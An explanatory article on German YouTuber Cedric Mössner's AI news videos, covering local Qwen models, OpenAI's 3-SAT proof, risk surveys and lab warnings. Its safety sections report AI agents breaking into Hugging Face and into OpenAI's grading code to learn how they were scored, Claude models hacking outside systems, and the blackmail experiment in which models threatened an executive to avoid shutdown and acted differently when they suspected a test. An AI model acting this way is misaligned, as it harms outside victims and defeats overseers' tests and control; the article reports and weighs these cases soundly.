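# Cedric Mössner's AI news commentary on OpenAI, rival labs, open models and releases

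## Who is Cedric Mössner, and what do his AI news videos cover?

Cedric Mössner is a German computer scientist and YouTuber who publishes under the name The Morpheus. He has taught programming and other IT subjects since 2012 and now also comments on technology news, with artificial intelligence as a regular topic. His AI videos cover the companies that build large AI models, models that viewers can run on their own computers, and how dangerous AI is. The videos are in German and appear on YouTube and his own video server.

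### From tutorials to news

Mössner studied computer science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concentrating on cryptography, IT security and machine learning, according to *Cedric Mössner*, an undated author profile on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO. In machine learning, the technique behind today's AI models, a program adjusts itself until its output fits a large set of examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

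In its profile, BTC-ECHO also reports that he was drawn to cryptocurrencies because he wanted "an honest tool which does not enable privileges for individuals", one that helps keep platforms such as WikiLeaks accessible and restores some of the anonymity people lose to surveillance. This view, reported in the third person, is about money and privacy and does not reliably show what he thinks of AI companies. It does place him in a part of the German tech scene where distrust of central gatekeepers is common.

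Most of his formal teaching material is on Udemy, a marketplace for online courses. *Cedric Mössner*, a page in the Comidoc course catalogue, listed 37 active courses in April 2025, with 31,024 students and about 306 hours of video. The longest is a 37-hour Python course for beginners, while an introduction to DevOps (the practice of running software as well as writing it) lasts an hour and a half. The two courses with the most students were free: one on React.js, a toolkit for building web pages, had about 4,700, and one on a graphical program for building neural networks had about 3,300. The paid course with the most students, on hacking websites, had about 2,800.

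The catalogue included an early AI course on PyTorch, one of the two best-known toolkits for building neural networks. Mössner last updated it in January 2018, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A course on the other toolkit, TensorFlow, followed. Comidoc counted only 490 students for the first and 66 for the second. The courses are still relevant to how much weight his AI videos deserve, because someone who has taught others to build small neural networks can install a model, test it and notice when a result looks odd. That experience helps much less in judging what happens inside a company like OpenAI, where he relies on published material like any other outside commentator.

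The newest material in the catalogue dated from February 2023, and he added nothing over the next two years. ChatGPT and its competitors became everyday products during that time, but the timing alone does not explain why he stopped. By August 2026, news was an established part of how he presented his work. As The Morpheus on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, he said that he had explained complicated IT simply since 2012 and that he covered the latest on tech, cybersecurity and AI.

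Mössner also contributed to *IT für Anfänger* ("IT for Beginners"), an introductory book that divides the field among contributors who work in it. He is one of several co-authors who joined David Kaselow, an IT project manager and consultant, and Adrian Pusch, a security specialist. The publisher, Espresso Tutorials, advertises the book with the promise that anyone can understand computer science. The chapter titles are questions a layperson might ask, such as why viruses make a computer ill or what language a computer speaks.

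### Two YouTube channels and a server

Mössner runs two YouTube channels. He teaches programming and computer science on the older one, The Morpheus Tutorials. On The Morpheus, he publishes technology news and commentary, including his AI news videos.

An undated author note for the beginners' book on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site says The Morpheus Tutorials has over 250,000 subscribers and The Morpheus over 150,000. Both numbers are rounded-down minimums, and they can't be added to get a combined audience because many people presumably subscribe to both channels. They also don't measure how many people watched a particular video, but they do give the right order of magnitude for his following. They also show how much he depends on YouTube, since his Mastodon account had about 3,480 followers in August 2026.

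The Morpheus discussed that dependence in *Youtube zwingt mich dazu* ("YouTube is forcing me to"), a video online by June 2026. He asked why social networks feel so broken today and whether a real alternative to Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X exists.

Mössner's videos also appear on a PeerTube server, which gives him a partial alternative to YouTube. PeerTube is free software that anyone can use to set up a video site, and whoever runs the server, rather than a platform company, decides what stays on it. Separate PeerTube sites can connect, so viewers on one can follow channels on another. Viewers' browsers can also share pieces of a video with each other, which reduces the load on the server. People can follow PeerTube channels from Mastodon too, because both use the ActivityPub protocol. PeerTube lacks YouTube's audience and recommendations, which is a good reason for a news channel to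 publish in both places.

### The news videos

The evidence about the AI news videos consists of the recordings themselves, their titles and descriptions, some chapter lists, and posts about them. Christian Spaan, who writes a German blog about free software, regularly embeds the videos there with title and description. His dates are the dates of his posts, and Mössner may have uploaded a video earlier. With that allowance, three AI news videos from the late summer and autumn of 2026 can be placed in time:

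- **By 27 August 2026:** a video on Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that people can download. Spaan, in *So gut wie Opus 5 (low) für meine eigene Grafikkarte?* ("As good as Opus 5 (low) for my own graphics card?"), embedded it from YouTube. Six days later Spaan, in *Opus 4.6 für die Heim-Grafikkarte!* ("Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!"), embedded what appears to be the same video from Mössner's server.
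- **By 7 September 2026:** a video on the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Spaan, in *Wie 1200 Agents HuggingFace hacken* ("How 1,200 agents hack Hugging Face"), took from the PeerTube server.
- **By 1 November 2026:** a video on how justified the fear of AI is. Spaan, in *Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?* ("What is there to the AI panic?"), credited it to another channel, Linux Guides, but the video and all its chapter links are on Mössner's server, so the credit is almost certainly a slip.

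Within about ten weeks, he covered a new model, a security incident and the general argument about risk. This is only a sample of his output.

The November video best shows how he structures a long piece. It runs for more than 32 minutes in five chapters, and the first four get gradually shorter, from almost ten minutes to just under seven. It opens with a scene on his own hardware, in a chapter titled "Meine Grafikkarte erpresst Kyle" ("My graphics card blackmails Kyle"). He then covers the people who test the large models, events that have already happened, and estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and closes with a chapter on where things stand. As in a lesson, viewers watch a concrete example before they hear the abstract dispute. The video's description also starts with something concrete, his aunt, who had told him that the subject simply frightens her.

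The Qwen video's title, as Spaan copied it from YouTube, also mentions Mössner's own hardware, with the phrase "my own graphics card". He can test a model that fits on his card at length and under conditions he controls, but for the largest models he has only the access their makers sell.

Mössner gives little opinion in the three video descriptions, all of which end in a question. For the Qwen video, he asked whether the model really changes how people can use AI, "or not quite yet", leaving the verdict to the video. For the Hugging Face video, he called the attack technically "extremely fascinating" for him and asked viewers for their reactions. His comment was about the engineering, and he didn't say in the description what he thinks of OpenAI's part in the attack.

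Titles are an even less reliable guide. The Qwen video has had two titles with the same description. One is a question comparing the model with Anthropic's Opus 5, presumably on its low-effort setting, and the other is an exclamation comparing it with the older Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only the second would think Mössner had declared Qwen and Opus 4.6 equal. YouTubers choose titles to win clicks and often change them after publication, so neither title is good evidence of what he concluded.

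### The terms behind the headlines

An AI lab here means a company that trains large AI models. The most relevant American labs are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is one of the Chinese labs. Training means showing a model enormous amounts of text and other data and correcting it slightly each time its prediction is off.

Those corrections change the model's parameters, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. The "27B" in Qwen 3.8 27B means it has 27 billion of them. They have to fit in a graphics card's memory for the model to run at full speed. At the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, they take up 54 gigabytes, more than any ordinary home card holds. Storing each in 4 bits reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes, plus some working memory for the conversation, which a good gaming card can hold. This is called quantisation, and it lowers the model's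 quality somewhat because every number becomes less exact. A claim that a home card can match a commercial model therefore depends on which version of the model was running.

Qwen 3.8 27B is an open-weight model, which means its maker has published its parameters, also called weights. Anyone can download the model and run it without an account or sending their text to a company. Users can also modify it, including its safeguards, and the maker cannot recall copies already in circulation. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", since the maker may well keep the training data and training code private. Both of the Qwen video's titles compare the model with Anthropic's Opus models, which are closed. Customers can use Opus models only through a service, and the company behind it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off.

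An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and waits. The agent receives a goal and proposes an action, such as a computer command. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next action. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent's abilities depend on the model and on the tools and network access people have given it. Many agents can run at the same time and build on each other's work, which is how a video about a single attack can have a number like 1,200 in its title.

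## What does he say about the AI companies, their releases and open models?

Mössner likes to test AI companies' releases on his own machines. In late 2026 he made videos about a model for his graphics card, AI on the devices in his home, and an OpenAI proof that he checked on his computer. His written descriptions are mostly questions, and several are about how much people depend on a few companies.

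### Can a home graphics card match Claude Opus 4.6?

Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B on 14 August 2026. Beliūnas (2026), who writes a newsletter on financial technology and AI, called it a "DeepSeek Moment", after the Chinese lab whose cheap open-weight model alarmed American competitors in early 2025. Some developers called it the most "civilization-changing 20 GB of data ever published", which Beliūnas found exaggerated.

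Mössner was less enthusiastic. His description left the verdict open and named no graphics card, test or result. But the title on Spaan's September post, "Opus 4.6 for the home graphics card!", makes a checkable claim. Mössner was using an existing comparison, which AInauten had reported by 17 August in *Alibaba’s Qwen 3.8 27B Rivals Opus 4.6 for Free Locally*. AInauten attributed it to a review by World of AI, not to independent benchmarks.

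Whether the model fits on a home graphics card depends first on its size. In theory, quantisation to 4 bits shrinks its parameters from 54 GB to 13.5 GB. Real 4-bit files are bigger because they keep some sensitive parts at higher precision and include scaling factors that turn the 4-bit codes back into usable numbers. The developers' figure of 20 GB is more realistic, and one 4-bit version of the predecessor, Qwen 3.6 27B, takes up 18.5 GB.

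The conversation also takes up memory, because the model saves intermediate results for every token (a word or part of one) to avoid reprocessing the whole text before writing the next. In erdaltoprak's Hacker News thread *Qwen 3.8 27B*, the user CMay reported 2.5 GB for 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 128,000 tokens would need about 10 GB, and the million-token window that AInauten mentions would need almost 80 GB, several times as much as the compressed model.

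With an 18.5 GB file, common cards can manage the following:

| Memory on the card | Example | With 32,000 tokens (21 GB) | With 128,000 tokens (28.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | RTX 5080 | No | No |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | Yes | No |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | Yes | Yes, with little to spare |

So a 16 GB card, a common size in good gaming PCs, can hold the theoretical 13.5 GB but not this file. Its owner can compress the model further, which reduces quality, or move part of it into the PC's ordinary memory, which slows it down. Local AI Master's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) recommends a single RTX 5090 for the predecessor at 4 bits, which is consistent with the table.

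How much quality a model loses through quantisation depends on how it is done. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 27B AutoRound INT4 wide MTP* gives results for two 4-bit versions of the predecessor. The 18.5 GB version passed 70% of 40 hard coding tasks, while a 26 GB version that keeps some large components at 16 bits passed 78%. Both passed 83% of 30 tasks that involve using tools. The gap in coding is only about three tasks, so luck may explain much of it. If the gap is real, it is bad news for owners of 24 GB cards, which can't fit the better version.

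The comparison with Opus 4.6 is plausible on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Morph's *Qwen 3.6 27B* gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 77.2% for Qwen 3.6 27B, so the newer Qwen needed to gain less than four points to match Opus 4.6. But the scores come from different set-ups. Alibaba ran Qwen in its own scaffold, the program that gives a model files and test results to work with, and a good scaffold can add several points.

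In April, a Hacker News user who had worked with both Opus and Qwen found the gap between them "much larger than the benchmark charts show". CMay gave the later Qwen 3.8 a better review, reporting that it was only the second local model, after Google's Gemma 4, to solve a private reasoning test. It took twelve and a half minutes and used five times as many tokens as Gemma 4. The title is therefore fair for short coding tasks that allow the model enough time and need little context, but too generous for long ones, where the conversation soon fills the graphics card's memory.

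"Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe" ("What I have learned about local AI"), a video from the same weeks, isn't Mössner's, although it looks like a companion piece. Spaan credited it to c't 3003, the video channel of the German computer magazine c't, and heise online, from the same publisher, hosts it. For 16 GB of fast memory, c't 3003 recommended a different model, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. In November it also recommended Qwen 3.8 27B, in a video that appears as heise online's *Lokale KI*, so Mössner was not alone in taking that model seriously.

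### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates the lag using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

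People with one graphics card are further behind than those three months because they have to use much smaller models. Models near the top of the open-weight rankings typically have a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. By the time of Mössner's Qwen video, Anthropic had followed Opus 4.6 with versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so a home model that matched Opus 4.6 would have been three releases behind.

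The small models do improve quickly. In *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a thread on the German hardware forum ComputerBase, a home user described running the next generation on two Intel cards by December. In many of his tests, he rated it on par with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. This is one person's impression, but GPT-4o is a much more modest comparison than a recent Opus.

### What does he want from open models?

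Mössner's most direct remark about open models is in the description of the video *Das Potential in eurer (alten) Hardware* ("The potential in your (old) hardware"), which Spaan posted on his blog, s3nnet, on 5 December. Mössner has several devices at home that run AI models, and he asks whether they and open-weight models could do the jobs people now need a cloud subscription for. He is interested in cost and independence, but he doesn't say everyone should leave the cloud. Spaan, not Mössner, filed the video under "digital sovereignty".

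Whether running models locally saves money depends on what hardware people already own. A 2,000-euro graphics card costs as much as about eight years of a subscription at 20 euros a month, and the subscriber gets better models the whole time. For most people, buying a card just to save money makes little sense. The old hardware in Mössner's title is different because its owner has already paid for it and only has to pay for electricity.

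Independence is the stronger argument. A provider can raise its price, withdraw a model or close an account, while a downloaded copy keeps working. But someone who swaps an Anthropic subscription for Qwen still depends on Alibaba to publish the weights of newer models, and Alibaba could stop at any time.

AInauten instead stressed privacy, saying that a local model suits teams that can't send their data to the cloud. Mössner didn't mention this in either description, although it would fit his older interest in protecting people from surveillance. The benefit holds as long as the model works only with local files. It shrinks when an agent searches the web or uses online services, because the agent then sends requests over the internet.

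He also left misuse out of both descriptions, though it is the most serious objection to open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) measured how soon hacking abilities reach downloadable models. On that estimate, defenders have about six to seven months between the first closed model with a given ability and an open-weight equivalent that anyone can run without supervision.

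Mössner's term, "Open-Weight-Modelle", is accurate. Beliūnas called the Qwen release both "open source AI" and an "open weights release" within a few lines. People often confuse the two, and the licences add to the confusion. Alibaba, for example, published Qwen 3.6 27B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially. But the files don't include the training data, so an outsider can't rebuild the model from them. Mössner wants to run a model at home, and he needs only the weights for that.

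### Altman and the memory at home

The December video opens with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Wietlisbach (2026), in *Sam Altman wird nach RAM-Aussage zur Lachnummer*, reported for the Swiss news site watson on 6 November that Altman had got into trouble over a remark about RAM, a computer's working memory. According to Spaan (2026), in *About: The Altmann Attitude*, Altman had asked whether RAM wouldn't be better off in a data centre. Spaan saw "fantasies of total control" in the remark.

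Mössner wrote, more drily, that Altman thinks "my RAM" is in the wrong place at home. If Spaan's account is right, Altman asked a rhetorical question and Mössner reported it as an opinion. That is a fair reading, but it is sharper than what Altman asked. It is also more pointed than Mössner's description of the Hugging Face attack, in which he did not comment on OpenAI's conduct.

The remark came at a bad time. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites the market researcher IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. Data centres therefore compete for memory with people who want to run AI at home, and make their upgrades more expensive.

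There is nevertheless a good technical argument for using data centres. To write one token, a computer has to read every parameter the model uses for it. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB per second from its memory, so with 13.5 GB of parameters it can produce at most about 130 tokens per second. Ordinary PC memory manages roughly 90 GB per second, which limits the same model to six or seven. A data centre can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for many customers at the same time, so each gigabyte of its memory produces far more tokens than a gigabyte in a PC that sits idle for most of the day.

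Home users can get around part of this with a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The "A3B" in Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B means that it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads only 1.5 GB per token, so even ordinary memory could in theory deliver 60 tokens per second. All the parameters together need at least 17.5 GB, but c't 3003 could still recommend the model for 16 GB cards because the part that spills over into slower memory slows it down less.

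Mössner's own approach was to combine machines. The second chapter of his video is called "Four devices share the work" and the third "A model that fits on none of my devices". Giving each device its own model and tasks is simple and fast, but it doesn't help with a model that is too big for any one of them. For that, people have to split the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The first device computes its layers and sends the result over the network to the second, and so on. Four devices with 16 GB each can hold a 50 GB model this way, but they can't write a single answer four times as fast, because each has to wait for the one before it.

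The answer to Mössner's question is probably yes for many everyday jobs, such as summaries, translations and short programs. A household that wants the quality of the newest closed models, or quick answers from a very large model, will still need the subscription.

### OpenAI's proofs

Mössner has also covered OpenAI's research. By 9 November he had made a video about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Spaan posted on s3nnet under the title *OpenAI stellt die Informatik-Forschung auf den Kopf?!* ("Is OpenAI turning computer science research upside down?!"). Mössner explained in the description that OpenAI says its AI has refuted a basic assumption of computer science, and that anyone who studied the subject, as he did, knows the work that builds on that assumption.

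The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition has three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis it always stays at least some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

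Mössner attributed the claim to OpenAI, and it held up. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. "Basic assumption" is also a fair description, since many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" remains correct, but it is no longer a reason to believe that the problem is hard.

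Mössner's focus on OpenAI leaves out Anthropic. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's own refutation on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI published. Mössner also asks in his description who does all the work in such a case. At Anthropic the model had the central idea, but researchers produced the simpler proofs that Fortnow described, and somebody still has to go through years of papers to see which conclusions survive.

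Mössner went further in *Die Monopolisierung der Forschung* ("The monopolisation of research", 2026), an s3nnet video that Spaan posted on 2 December. He had run one of OpenAI's proofs on his own computer, and the run finished before he had read the abstract. He asked whether we are turning into pets that use results they no longer understand.

The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean is free, and anyone with the proof file can repeat the check without OpenAI's permission or help. The word "monopolisation" is therefore too strong for checking proofs. It fits finding them better, because a few companies own the strongest models and decide which problems to use their computing power on.

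The worry about understanding is more justified. When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but a person still has to check that those definitions express the intended theorem. A successful check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis case is encouraging because specialists understood the refutation well enough to simplify it within days. But they may not have time to do that for every proof if the "flood of AI research" in the title of Mössner's first chapter continues.

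## How does he treat safety incidents and warnings about AI?

Mössner was fascinated by the engineering of the Hugging Face attack. In his description of it, he names OpenAI but leaves open whether the failure was in AI safety, IT security or both. In his title, he attributes the hacking to 1,200 agents.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at one of the society's institutes helped develop. The assignment included breaking into software, but not into a real company.

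METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. The number in Mössner's title is right for the agents that communicated but about 500 too high for those that attacked. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) wrote that 400 agents had cooperated in the break-in, but METR's count is better evidence because it comes from an investigation.

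The 1,200 agents were copies of a few OpenAI models, each with its own task. If a handful of copies had escaped separately, that would mainly have shown that the test environment had holes. A shared message board is more worrying because it makes one agent's discovery available to all the others. It makes sense that Mössner, who has taught IT security for years, would find that technically interesting.

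METR also looked for a motive, and the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That fits how companies train such models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to solve the task this way, but it can also learn to find out what the grader rewards. METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

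An incident at OpenAI supports the same point. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. At one minute per event, a person would have needed about seven working weeks. The company apologised for the disruption and advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let programs use an account.

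### Safety, security and blame

The German word *Sicherheit* covers both security and safety. Security means keeping attackers out of a system, while safety means that the system does no harm even when nobody is attacking it. The incident was a security failure for Hugging Face, because an outsider got in. For OpenAI, it was a failure of both security and safety, because its barriers did not hold and its models used the opening to do something no one had asked them to do.

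The remedy depends on whether the main failure was one of security or safety. If it was security, OpenAI needs better isolation, and it has since added some. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. If it was safety, isolation only delays the problem, because customers want agents to work on the open internet. An agent that attacks a company to learn about its grader is a problem wherever it runs. The safety failure is therefore more serious, although better isolation would probably have prevented this attack.

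OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". That phrase understates what happened to Hugging Face, which had to clean up a real intrusion. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Mössner's video was online ten weeks earlier, so it could not have covered the lawsuit.

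Much depends on whether the incident was "foreseeable". OpenAI can point out that it took the precaution of trying to isolate the agents, but this also helps California, because a company isolates agents when it expects that they might do damage. In the ComputerBase article *KI und Kontrollverlust*, Frischholz found it remarkable how surprised OpenAI, Anthropic and others seemed by the year's incidents. Cooperation among hundreds of supposedly separate agents was harder to predict than a single escape. But California doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the message board if it can show that some kind of break-out was likely and the barriers were too weak to prevent it.

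Mössner's title focuses on the agents and describes the events accurately, but it would be misleading as an account of who was responsible, since OpenAI chose the models, the task and the barriers.

### Who made the video about AI panic?

"Was ist dran an der KI-Panik?" should be the best source for Mössner's view of the risks, if he made it. Spaan credits the video to Linux Guides, but it is hosted on Mössner's server, whereas the Linux Guides video in s3nnet's *Rescuezilla* came from YouTube and had a presenter called Jean. This suggests the video is Mössner's, but people can host other people's videos, so its views can't be ascribed to him.

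### Would an AI blackmail Kyle?

The Kyle in the first chapter's title is almost certainly Kyle Johnson, a fictional executive in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A model running on a home graphics card presumably takes the role that the researchers gave to large commercial models.

In the original experiment, the model worked as an email agent for an invented company. It read in the company's mail that Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it learned that he was having an affair. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies and recorded whether each one used the affair to threaten him. When the models faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and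 the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers built the scene so that the model had a motive, a secret, little time and few other ways to prevent the shutdown. The numbers therefore don't mean that an office assistant will blackmail its boss 96 times out of 100. The model may also have been following a pattern from the novels and film scripts it was trained on, in which an affair usually matters to the plot. The researchers acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

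In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI scheming more generally, comparing it with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. That criticism applies less to the blackmail study than it would to a single alarming transcript, because its researchers repeated the scenario many times and varied the conditions. The study is still weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur outside a test.

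The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This complicates the experiment's own numbers, because a model that behaves well in a test may have noticed that it was being tested.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had passed this evaluation without any blackmail. Better training is the simplest explanation, but the story of Kyle had been public for months by then, and newer models are better at recognising artificial situations. The result shows that these models don't resort to blackmail in a well-known test, but not what they would do in a scenario they don't recognise.

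Someone with a graphics card can contribute by rewriting the story, removing the affair or renaming Kyle to see what makes the difference. This takes many runs, because one threatening email shows only that the model can write one. With three threats in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. A hundred runs would give a useful estimate, though only for that model and that story.

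### Who tests the largest models?

Outsiders need the makers' permission to test the largest closed models thoroughly. A paying customer can't see a model's training, its unreleased versions or the logs of a failed experiment. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because it had more access than a customer gets.

That access has recently improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

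This is much better than a company grading itself, but it still depends on the company's permission. An evaluator who needs continued access has a reason to be careful about embarrassing the company, even if no one says so. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

### What has already happened?

During tests, AI models also entered the systems of real companies other than Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything in those four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported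 that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

The causes differ. At Anthropic, people had accidentally left the models a way out and given them false information about where they were. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone coordinated with one another. Neither company describes a model fighting for its survival, as one does in the story of Kyle. The agents went too far in pursuit of a task or a score. For someone frightened by the subject, like the aunt in the video's description, this danger is less dramatic than a model fighting to survive, but so far it is better documented.

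### The end of the world in per cent

The video's fourth chapter is called "Weltuntergang in Prozent". Percentages of this kind are personal degrees of belief rather than measurements, because there are no past cases of advanced AI ending civilisation to count. They depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as doom.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question mentioned humans losing control of AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%. A catastrophe with one specified cause can't be more likely than the same catastrophe from any AI-related cause, so the wording alone apparently doubled the estimate.

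*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports much lower numbers from a forecasting tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is weak evidence that they can predict an unprecedented event decades away. The specialists know the technology better, but people who expect a disaster are more likely to choose a career in preventing it.

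Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That category is broader than extinction, so his figure can't be read as five times the survey's median. Both studies also predate the break-ins of 2026. They support the conclusion that many informed people consider the risk too large to ignore, but they don't establish whether it is 1% or 20%.

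### Are the labs' warnings honest?

Amodei's percentage is also hard to interpret because he sells the technology he warns about. In the descriptions of his AI videos, Mössner takes no side on whether such warnings are evidence or marketing. He could run software himself to check a proof OpenAI announced, but no program can check a chief executive's prediction of catastrophe.

The suspicion that such warnings are marketing has a solid basis. A company that says its product could destroy the world is also saying that the product is enormously powerful, which investors and customers like to hear. Stoppel (2026), in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, reported for the German broadcaster n-tv that critics see calculation behind the apocalyptic scenarios from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The practice is known as "doom trolling". Anthropic has also used the theme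 in its advertising. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a commercial about asking the "hard questions" on AI.

Regulation can also help a large company, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small competitor can't. In September, Amodei warned that AI could paralyse large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists, and he asked the US government to steer the pace of research. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. In *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt*, Reinboth told readers of the German magazine Krautreporter that they needn't be afraid, because Amodei had other reasons for his demand. Amodei may have had other reasons, but that doesn't show that readers needn't be afraid, since a warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits from it.

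The best argument for taking the warnings seriously is that some of them hurt the people or companies that give them. Reinboth also mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned because he thought his work was becoming too dangerous. Giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies is hard to explain as advertising. When Anthropic reports that its own models broke into other people's computers, it invites lawsuits and worries cautious customers. And in the Hugging Face case, the victim published its own account, so OpenAI isn't the only source for the attack.

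In *Die KI-Riesen stecken in einem gefährlichen Teufelskreis*, Vogel (2026) offers an explanation for why people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it: the companies are in a race in which safety loses out, even though many of those involved have the best intentions. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and it may believe that the winner would be less careful. Sincere fear is therefore compatible with continued building, although sceptics often say that people who really believed in the danger would stop. This reasoning is also very convenient for a company that wants to continue, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is sincere.

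*Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported in November that the Center for AI Safety, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had disputed that Anthropic is a safe AI company, shortly before the company's planned stock market flotation. The Center organised a well-known 2023 statement, signed by Amodei, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while Pinker has long considered such fears overblown. People who disagree about that risk can still object to how a company uses its safety reputation, because it may be right about the danger and handle it badly.

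It makes sense to split a lab's warning into claims and check each one. Amodei's warning of an internet in ruins goes far beyond anything the agents did in July. But we now know that agents can break into a real company without being told to, and the evidence for that doesn't come only from the labs.
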